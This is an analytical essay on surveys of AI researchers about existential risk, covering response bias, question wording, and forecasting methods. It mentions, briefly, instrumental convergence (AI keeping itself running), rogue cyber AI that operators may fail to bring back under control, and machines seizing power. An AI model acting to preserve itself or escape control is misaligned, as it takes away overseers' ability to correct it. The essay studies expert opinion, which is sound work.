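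This is a good reply to the claim that committed campaigners produced the 5%, but it is less effective against subtler selection. Among researchers who had never thought much about the issue, those with a vague unease about AI may still have been keener to answer questions about its future. The median is also a crude measure here, because people like round numbers and many answer exactly 5%. One group could be noticeably less worried than another and still have the same median.

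AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to reply, but their effect on the result can be estimated. Nearly all of them would have said that they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, and only 10.3% of respondents said so. Of every 100 respondents, 58 put the risk at 5% or more. If those 58 included everyone who had given the subject a great deal of thought, removing that group of about 10 would leave 48 out of 90, or 53%, which is still a small majority.

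Other people, like Dietterich, refuse because they object to the questions or to this kind of research. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. From these few replies, AI Impacts suggests that about 10% of non-respondents may stay away because of their opinions, and says the effect would be small.

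The arithmetic supports this if the 10% is right. Non-respondents make up 85% of the people invited, so 10% of them is 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of these refusers put the risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share of researchers who put the risk at 5% or more would be 53% instead of 58%. But twelve replies are far too few to establish the 10%. If 30% of non-respondents stayed away for such reasons, the true share would be 43%, and most researchers would not see at least a 5% risk.

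Recipients might also have guessed the topic from the organisations' names. In 2022 the survey's leader sent out invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned about extinction from AI for many years. Before any reminders, 8% or 9% of recipients replied to each combination of logos. She calls this an informal trial, not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the e-mail. Still, a strong attraction to the institute's name would probably have made a noticeable difference to the reply rates.

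### Which kinds of researcher declined

For the 2023 survey, the team looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person on the list. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations, and 84% for people in Asia.

Critics are right that senior people decline to answer. This affects the result only if senior people hold different views, and among those who did reply, seniority made little difference to the probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome. Industry and academic researchers both gave extinction a median probability of 5%. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people on the list. Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10%, so more replies from them would probably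 have raised the overall estimate.

These checks work only if famous professors who don't respond think like those who do. The team's comparison would treat Mitchell and Dietterich, who are both prominent, as the same kind of non-respondent, although only Dietterich's reason for not responding was related to his views on AI risk.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility of a bias in the other direction, in which surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers would probably expect powerful AI to arrive sooner. Their effect on the risk figures is less clear, since a person can believe that AI will soon be extremely capable and fear it for that reason.

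### How far the result could be wrong

Suppose that 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, which is close to the real figure of 38%. Of every 100 people invited, 15 replied, so six gave such an answer. Without assumptions about the 85 who didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of them put the risk that high, to 91%, if all of them do.

Either end of this range would require a very strange pattern of replies. The true share could be 6% only if every worried researcher on the list replied and fewer than one in ten of the others did. It could be 91% only if every unworried researcher replied and about 7% of the worried ones did.

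A more realistic approach is to assume that worried people were somewhat more likely to reply. If 40 of 100 respondents are worried, and worried people were three times as likely to answer, each unworried respondent would represent three times as many researchers as each worried one. The 60 unworried respondents would count as 180, and the true share of worried researchers would be 40 out of 220, or about 18%. In general, if *s* is the share of respondents who are worried, and worried people are *k* times as likely to reply, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

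The table below applies the formula to the 40% in this example and to ESPAI's 58%. In each column, "worried" means giving at least the probability in the column's heading.

| How likely worried people are to reply, compared with others | True share who put the risk at 10% or more | True share who put the risk at 5% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% | 73% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 58% |
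| 1.5 times as likely | 31% | 48% |
| Twice as likely | 25% | 41% |
| 3 times as likely | 18% | 32% |
| 5 times as likely | 12% | 22% |

Although 58% of respondents saw at least a 5% risk, such researchers may not be a majority of everyone on the list. Their share of the list would be below half if they were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, and nobody can rule out a difference of that size. It is much safer to say that they are more than a tiny fringe. Even if they were five times as likely to reply, they would make up more than a fifth of the list, or about 4,000 people.

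Estimates of the bias depend on debatable assumptions. If researchers with the same job, region and seniority reply at the same rate whatever they think about AI risk, the true figures are close to the published ones, because those characteristics made little difference to the answers. That assumption is probably too favorable to the survey. A more cautious one is that worried researchers were between half and twice as likely to reply as others. The true figure behind the published 40% could then be anywhere from 25% to 57%.

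Since the invitation didn't mention risk, it seems reasonable to assume that worried researchers were at most twice as likely to reply as others. Working in industry had the strongest influence that the team measured, and it only reduced the chance of a reply to 61% of the average. For worried researchers to be three times as likely to reply, a third of them would have had to reply, compared with 11% of the others. But the limit of two is a judgement, and the true figure could be higher, because opinions can influence people more than their jobs do and some recipients will have recognised the survey.

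AI Impacts has suggested measuring non-response bias by paying some people much more than $50 to respond. Suppose a large payment raised the response rate to 50% in a randomly chosen group, and 40% of those who responded again put the risk at 10% or more. The possible range for the share of everyone invited who hold that view would shrink from 6–91% to 20–70%. More usefully, if the answers hardly changed when so many reluctant people joined in, it would be hard to argue that reluctance had much to do with opinions about risk. A cheaper check would be to compare people who answered the first e-mail with those who needed four reminders, who are probably more like the people who never answered.

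### Funders and missing conferences

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Both have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Existential risk from AI is one of the movement's main causes, and critics suspect that researchers who take this money will want to find that experts are worried.

AI Impacts answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. It also points out that much of the money went to respondents. It would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce the same bias to keep a donor happy. This is a fair answer to the accusation of dishonesty, but it doesn't address the more ordinary problem that funders choose people who already share their interests, and those people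 may write questions that seem neutral to them and slanted to somebody like Dietterich.

The team registered its analysis plan before it had the results. It has also published the questions and the anonymised answers, so a critic who thinks the team chose a convenient statistic can calculate another one.

Ideally, a team with a different outlook would run the same survey. The closest so far is a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, though Zhang and another team member, Allan Dafoe, had both worked on the first ESPAI. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 researchers contacted (20%) took part. All had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in every round of ESPAI. ESPAI had already found 5% in 2016, so a steady growth in worry can't explain the difference. Even 2% would be an extraordinary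 level of risk for any other technology, but the comparison suggests that the 5% is imprecise.

Mitchell's complaint that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics concerns who was on the survey's list, so a higher response rate would not fix it. Adding those researchers would probably not change the headline figure much, because there are fewer of them. If the team had added 1,000 ethics researchers to its list of about 20,000, and all of them had put the risk below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would have fallen from 58% to 55%. Their absence matters more when people describe the results as the views of "AI experts" in general. Ethics researchers might also have ranked the harms of AI quite differently from the people who build it.

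The team widened its list from two venues to six in 2023, and researchers from the four added venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on the exact choice of venues. But all six publish mainly technical work, so it is little evidence for or against Mitchell's point.

### What other groups say

Other surveys have asked different people, and usually different questions. Grace and colleagues describe two. In 2022, Julian Michael and others surveyed researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language. About 5% of the target group replied (327 of 6,323), and 36% of those agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, the polling company Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where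 "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% were optimistic.

The professors may not disagree with ESPAI's respondents, even though they sound much more cheerful. In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. A professor who believed AI had a 90% chance of going wonderfully and a 10% chance of killing everyone could truthfully tell a pollster that she was optimistic.

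The 2025 survey of why experts disagree about P(doom), in which safety researchers differed sharply from academics and engineers, had 111 participants. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a central idea in the case for such concern. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running, because those aims are useful for almost any goal. The least worried participants were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind.

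Learning the arguments may have caused this, or people who found the first argument unconvincing may not have bothered to read the rest. The same two explanations apply to the greater worry of safety researchers. They also apply to a similar pattern in ESPAI, where respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a median probability of 9%, and those who had thought little gave 5%. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of sceptics and see whether their estimates rose.

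A survey from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers from the existential risk and AI safety communities, had 59 respondents. Their dates for the arrival of advanced AI were much closer together than those in ESPAI. This may be partly because the summit survey asked about AI that could do 90% of tasks rather than all of them. The respondents also read the same forecasts and discuss them with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 59 people who have never met. The survey is useful for finding out what the leaders of AI safety organisations are planning for, but it can't replace a survey of AI researchers.

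Government officials often rely on a different set of advisers. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed people who work in national security for its *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). IST chose them over researchers and the public because decision-makers who misjudge what AI can do could depend on it too much in some areas and ignore it in others. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, IST's announcement of the results, reports that 42 experts completed the part on cybersecurity and 42 completed the part on nuclear weapons. Of the cybersecurity group, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce the risks from AI.

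IST asked whether operators could regain control of a cyber AI that had gone rogue, though it didn't express the danger as a P(doom). In response, 48% said that it depended entirely on how people had built and deployed the system, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. When asked to rank the top three risks to nuclear weapon systems, the nuclear specialists mostly chose more familiar human and technical failures. Two risks tied for first, each named by 62%: mistaken or ambiguous recommendations from AI, and people's habit of trusting a machine too readily when they have little time.

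| Survey | People who answered | Response rate | A finding about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2,778 authors from six technical venues | 15% | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 authors from two of those venues | 17% | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| Zhang and others, 2019 | 524 authors from the same two venues | 20% | Median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome |
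| Michael and others, 2022 | 327 computational linguistics researchers | 5% | 36% found a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible |
| Generation Lab, 2023 | 216 computer science professors | – | 17% were pessimistic about where AI will end up |
| Survey on P(doom), 2025 | 111 AI experts | – | 78% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | – | – |
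| IST, 2026 | 42 cybersecurity experts | – | 93% favoured mandatory rules on AI cyber risks |

Only the first three rows report answers to nearly the same question, so only those can be compared directly. The samples at the bottom of the table are also very small. Even if IST had drawn its 42 cybersecurity experts at random from the whole profession, the margin of error could be up to 15 points either way. That would still leave a clear majority of the profession in favour of mandatory rules. But 57% of the same group expected AI to shift the balance between attack and defence in favour of attackers in the near term, and that could easily be a minority view in the profession as a whole.

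## How the wording of a question changes the answer

ESPAI is unusually good evidence of how much wording matters, because the team often gave different versions of the same question to random groups of respondents. Random groups of this size should hold similar views, so a large gap between their answers must come mainly from the difference in the questions.

### Every task or every occupation

The 2023 survey asked 1,714 people when machines would reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 774 people when they would reach full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI means that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the team told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to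 consider feasibility, not adoption.

Respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50% chance only by 2116. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The gap between the two dates was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

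Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the HLMI and FAOL groups answered differently, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of the FAOL group may have allowed for a disaster that stopped progress. Before answering, the FAOL group also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that machines would take over late. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may have estimated when employers would replace everyone, although the question asked when machines could do the work.

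The hard cases seem a plausible cause, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. This may have made the FAOL group's answers better, because they had thought about real jobs, or worse, because a single unusual job dominated their thinking.

People who cite the survey mostly use the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

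### Naming a year or naming a probability

The team also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The forecast from people who named years reached 50% after 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who named probabilities. The raw answers show the same pattern. Among people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, but among people who named probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was only 30%.

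One possible reason is that each form makes certain answers easier to give. A person who thinks HLMI will never arrive can enter 0% each time when asked for three probabilities. If asked when HLMI will be 90% likely, the same person has to write "never" or invent a distant date, and the wording implies that such a date exists.

Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight both equally. The choice matters less for judging whether opinion has changed. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years. In 2023 even the longer of the two forecasts was 34 years, so researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner whichever form is used.

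Some changes in wording have no detectable effect. The team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave examples of such research. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias in AI models, but this made no detectable difference to the answers. Overall, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority.

### From three answers to one date

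To combine the two forms, the team had to turn each person's three answers into a full forecast. Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. A computer fits a smooth curve to these points, which gives a probability that HLMI will have arrived by any year. The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times and that has two adjustable numbers. The team then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability on person *i*'s curve that HLMI arrives by year *t*, the forecast for *n* people is:

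*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The published date of 2047 is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

The team could not sensibly average the years directly, because a few people gave enormous numbers. It entered 100,000,000 years for anyone who wrote "never", so one such answer among 1,000 people would add 100,000 years to the average.

Averaging probabilities avoids this, but it can produce a date that nobody chose. If half of the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%, the average would make 2047 the 50% date, though no respondent chose it. Real respondents disagree almost as widely. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 chances ranging from 1% to 60%.

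He also criticised the choice of curve. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot match all three of a respondent's answers, so it misrepresents what some people said. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98%. But when he tried curves that matched all three answers exactly, the group forecast hardly changed.

Decisions about what to combine matter far more. Adamczewski's preferred forecast gives tasks and occupations equal weight and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. It reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years after the usual headline date. He recommends quoting a range instead, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling stops readers from picking whichever date suits them, but it also produces a compromise between two answers when nobody knows why they differ. Reporting the task and occupation dates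 separately would be more informative where there is room.

### Four questions about catastrophe

ESPAI's general question about the long run asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The three direct questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows how the questions differed and what Grace and colleagues found in 2023.

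| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
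| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

In both 2022 and 2023, people asked about losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than people asked about an AI catastrophe of any kind. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The three-point gap between the 2023 means is unlikely to be due to chance in who received which question. Psychologists have found the same pattern in other topics and call it the conjunction fallacy. People often think a specific story is more probable than a general statement that includes it.

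Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean by less than two points. Perhaps most respondents think the danger, if real, will come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The general question had the lowest mean, though it should have had the highest, since it assumes that HLMI exists and its worst category could include disasters other than extinction and disempowerment. People probably gave lower numbers because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so every point they gave to an extremely bad outcome had to come from a better one. A question about extinction alone doesn't remind them of the alternatives.

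The median was 5% or 10% in every version, so the typical respondent seems to have considered the risk small but far from negligible. The mean was much less stable. It more than doubled from the lowest version to the highest, so anyone who quotes it should say which question it came from.

### What "disempowerment" adds

AI Impacts says it added the phrase about disempowerment to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people were still alive. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment a 4% chance should therefore answer 5%. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and considers disempowerment impossible should also answer 5%, so readers can't tell these two people apart from the published answers.

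This makes "extinction" a loose summary of the results. Scientific American described the headlines in January 2024 as variations on the theme that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts accepts that such a summary can mislead. It sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total, because several respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. People who hear "extinction" may also think of causes such as a deliberate attack by machines and overlook a gradual handover of power. Asking about extinction and the other outcomes in two separate questions would show how much of the total is extinction.

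### Asking for the greatest worry

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan's University College London team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. Of the 4,260 researchers in the final analysis, 3,718 wrote a reply. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* notes that the survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

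Malicious use was the most common topic, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, less than hype about AI (5.1%).

These figures depend on how the team sorted the replies into its 51 categories. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". The team put another 4.0% of replies under alignment and control, and 1.0% under disempowerment. One reply in the disempowerment category described the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable, an outcome that ESPAI's direct questions would cover.

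The three categories add up to 8.4%, but the share of people in them may be smaller because one reply could fall into up to three categories. Some replies about alignment also concerned ordinary decisions rather than catastrophes. Even with a generous definition, only a small minority named existential risk as their greatest worry.

The survey asked about researchers' greatest worry, so the figure doesn't show how many of them take existential risk seriously. A person's greatest worry depends on how likely, bad and close each problem seems, and on which one she thinks about most. If every AI researcher considered existential risk their second greatest worry about AI, the survey would have recorded 0% for it.

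Question format made a large difference in the same survey. According to Tech Brew, 77% of the researchers chose misinformation when they could select any number of harms from a list, but fewer than 9% wrote about it when they had to name their greatest worry. Researchers who named a different worry may still be concerned about misinformation, and the same applies to existential risk.

ESPAI's respondents gave answers similar to the other survey's when they received a question closer to the one it used. The team asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. The two surveys' results therefore agree fairly well. In both, researchers worry most about harms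 that are already visible, and many also see a real chance of something much worse.

Each team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied scientific opinion is, and keeps people from describing AI's risks in their own terms. They have a point about a single median, which makes guesses look like measurements. But the full ESPAI results do show disagreement. For example, one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, while many others put the chance at or near zero.

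AI Impacts defends the use of probabilities by arguing that policy already depends on guesses about the future. A government that rushes a technology or regulates it carefully is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, and estimates from many well-informed people may be better than the decision-makers' own assumptions. AI Impacts also criticises the London survey for excluding 20% of the completed questionnaires and for a response rate of 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only complete responses from people who had ticked a consent box, which is a good reason to exclude the others. They put their response rate at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' figure of 4% is consistent with counting only the responses in the final analysis.

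The text box is better for learning what is on researchers' minds, because the survey team doesn't suggest a topic. It can't measure a concern that researchers hold but don't put first. To measure that, the survey team has to ask everyone about the same risk, even though the question itself brings the risk to mind.

### Asking researchers about their own field

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its members, asking them to judge claims about AI research itself. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the wider project that included this survey. A panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by AAAI president Francesca Rossi, examined 17 topics and collected comments from the AI community from summer 2024 to spring 2025.

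O'Donovan and colleagues report that, in a survey with 475 respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They also report that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% had the opposite preference.

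Researchers' expertise should count for more when they judge current methods than when they predict the fate of humanity, because the first is closer to their daily work. But the question's wording limits what the answers can show. Someone who expects AGI within five years from an idea nobody has had yet could be among the 76%, so the result is compatible with both early and late dates for AGI.

The 77% figure is harder to interpret because few people would argue for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. A researcher who wanted both to build AGI and to make it safe would have had to choose between goals she considered compatible. Neither result measures how dangerous members thought AGI would be, so the AAAI survey can't confirm or refute ESPAI's figures on catastrophe.

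### When 5% becomes one in millions

The most striking evidence on wording comes from a test in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates from the general public how likely AI was to cause extinction. The test accompanied the institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters explained their estimates of threats to humanity (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

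People who received an ordinary probability question gave a median answer of 5%. Others first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of about 750,000.

It is unclear whether the lower number is what people believed. The examples may have corrected a tendency to use 5% for anything that seems unlikely, but they may also have suggested that a sensible answer should be close to the chance of being struck by lightning. The test changed the examples and the answer format together, so it can't show which caused the drop. A follow-up could randomly assign people to answer either in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without examples.

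AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines ESPAI. It argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny fraction. If thinking about rare events made people give much lower estimates, those who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower numbers than others, but they give somewhat higher ones.

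The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates could also have entered 0% or 1%, and their median was still 5% until the format changed. The comparison with people who had thought about the subject is more persuasive, although people who are worried about AI may spend more time thinking about it. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might apply to researchers, but they expect training in mathematics and knowledge of AI to make it smaller.

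AI Impacts also says that, to its knowledge, the effect has been seen only once, and that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more reliable. Both are good reasons not to replace 5% with 1 in 15 million, but they don't justify ignoring the problem, because the team could easily test for the effect by giving a random part of its next sample the rare examples and the "1 in X" format. If the researchers' median stayed near 5%, one of the most serious doubts about the survey would largely disappear. If it fell below 1 in 1,000, it would be hard to treat any particular number as the researchers' settled opinion.

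### Questions that assume too much

Dietterich objects that some of ESPAI's questions require people to assume that HLMI will be built. He told Scientific American that not every researcher takes this for granted, and that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. The assumption affects how people should read the result. If someone thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever being built, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it is, HLMI adds only five percentage points to her overall risk estimate.

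However, the objection doesn't explain the survey's high numbers. Of the four questions about catastrophe, only the general one requires people to assume HLMI, and it produced the lowest mean. The direct questions refer to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so people who doubt that HLMI is possible could answer 0%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" and left it unclear what the AI could do or when. Two people who both answer 10% may therefore be thinking of different events, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus and a machine seizing power. A government would need different policies to prevent each of these.

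Naming a mechanism wouldn't necessarily produce lower estimates. The question about loss of control comes closest to what van Erven wanted, and it had the highest median and mean of the four questions. A detailed scenario can make a danger seem more likely by making it easier to imagine. It would be better to ask about several mechanisms as well as the total risk, and to check that no single mechanism gets a higher probability than the total.

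Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to the critics that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Her argument justifies asking about extinction, but it doesn't settle how to word the question.

ESPAI also includes a question that leans towards the sceptics' view. The team asked 671 people to what extent others' concerns about future risks from AI "are due to misunderstandings of AI research", and 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". A journalist could use the same survey to write that most AI researchers largely blame misunderstanding for people's fears, or that most see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Both would be accurate, and they are compatible, because a researcher can think that the public fears the wrong things for bad reasons and still believe that AI poses risks.

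### The same problems in interviews

Interviewers' questions can influence answers in all of these ways, but readers seldom see the questions. Anyone can check Dietterich's complaint by reading ESPAI's questionnaire, but a newspaper usually prints only the answer. If a researcher is quoted as saying that AI could kill everyone, the reporter may have asked what worried her most, and she brought up extinction herself. Or the reporter may have asked whether AI could kill everyone and received a reluctant yes, which shows only that she wouldn't rule it out.

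"What is your P(doom)?" is a worse question than any of ESPAI's four because it doesn't define doom, give a time frame, or say whether to assume that advanced AI will be built. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance of HLMI this century. If it is built, she expects a 20% chance that humanity permanently loses power, and she thinks a quarter of those cases would end in extinction. She could truthfully answer 20% (permanent loss of power, assuming HLMI is built), 12% (permanent loss of power from HLMI this century) or 3% (extinction from HLMI this century). If three reporters each quoted a different one of these answers, readers could think they came from three people who disagree.

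Definitions can't explain every difference between experts' estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. They clearly disagree about the risk itself. A smaller gap, such as between 5% and 15%, may come from definitions alone.

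A question about the probability of a catastrophe can also be ambiguous about whether to account for efforts to prevent it. The organisers of the Harvard event added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses to ESPAI's question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists this among the possible reasons for the audience's much higher answers. Someone who expects governments to step in may give a low probability as a forecast but a high one if asked to assume that nobody interferes. People who warn about AI to persuade others to act may have the higher probability in mind.

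Interviewers can clear up all of this by asking whether an expert means extinction, by when, and what would have to happen first. If someone expects machines to do every task by 2047 but every job only by 2116, an interviewer can ask why, whereas Grace and colleagues could only list possible explanations after the survey had closed. An interviewer can also restate a number in another form, asking an expert who says 5% whether she means one chance in 20, and whether she would still say so after comparing it with the risk of being killed by lightning.

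Before sending out its survey, the ESPAI team had AI researchers and students try out new questions and explain aloud what they thought the questions meant. The team used their comments to improve the wording. These conversations were a form of interview, and they could catch misunderstandings that would not show up in a table of percentages.

Follow-up questions can also lead people towards an answer. An interviewer who keeps asking "But couldn't it go wrong?" will hear more about danger than one who keeps asking for evidence. Experts may also adjust their answers to seem reasonable to the interviewer. Because each interview is different, the results are hard to compare. Interviewers could reduce these problems by first asking a published survey question, word for word, and recording the answer before discussing it. Readers could then compare that answer with thousands of others and also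 learn what the expert meant by it.

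## Research interviews and forecasting panels

Some researchers question a small group of experts at length and analyse everyone's answers, to try to learn both why experts hold their views and how many share them.

### How a research interview works

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, using a list of 14 questions known as a topic guide. With a topic guide, the interviewer covers the same subjects with everyone but can follow up unexpected answers. The questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether companies would release systems that could do such research or keep them for themselves, and what risks might follow. Participants heard a definition of each technical term when it first came up. An "intelligence explosion", for example, meant AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people. Two participants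 who disagreed about an intelligence explosion were therefore disagreeing about the same thing, which may not be true of two people who give their P(doom) to different reporters.

The team used software to transcribe the recordings and removed the names. They then coded the transcripts, which means labeling passages that make a similar point and counting the transcripts that contain each label. Field developed the labels alone. In many studies, a second person independently codes some of the transcripts to measure how often two coders agree, but Field and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such measure.

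The team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to sort participants into camps for the charts. A separate copy classified each participant's position from the transcript and picked out supporting quotes. Using separate copies was sensible because it kept one participant's answers from affecting how another's were classified. But the team's example prompt also included whether the participant worked at a leading AI company, a university or somewhere else. Claude might therefore classify a vague answer as sceptical because it came from a professor, which matters because the difference between companies and universities is one of the study's main findings. The team could easily check for this by removing the affiliations and running the classification again.

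Field and colleagues had to account for all 25 people they interviewed, whereas a reporter would probably have quoted only the three or four most interesting. But the participants are anonymous, so readers can't find out what shares they own or what they have said elsewhere. One company researcher praised the company's leaders for encouraging staff to think about the dangers. A reporter would have asked other employees whether that was true, but a study of opinions only has to record that the researcher believed it.

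### What the 25 researchers said

Most of the 20 participants who placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks feared its effect on other dangers. The idea that it would amplify every other AI risk came up in 18 of the 25 transcripts, and the fear that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17. Only six participants raised the concentration of power in whichever company or country automated AI research first. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, though readers can spot the mismatch because the paper also reports the counts.

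The topic guide probably increased the figure of 20, because the interviewer asked participants to compare this risk with others only after a long discussion of automated AI research, in a question that named the risk. In the University College London survey, researchers could write down any worry, and few mentioned existential risk. Someone who would have written "misinformation" there could sincerely call automated research one of the most urgent risks after talking about it for half an hour.

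Long interviews also reveal mixed opinions. Of the 25 interviewees, 16 expressed doubt at some point that AI progress would become explosive, and 20 named automated research as a severe risk, so at least 11 did both. A survey that asked only whether they expected an intelligence explosion could have counted these people as sceptics without recording their concern.

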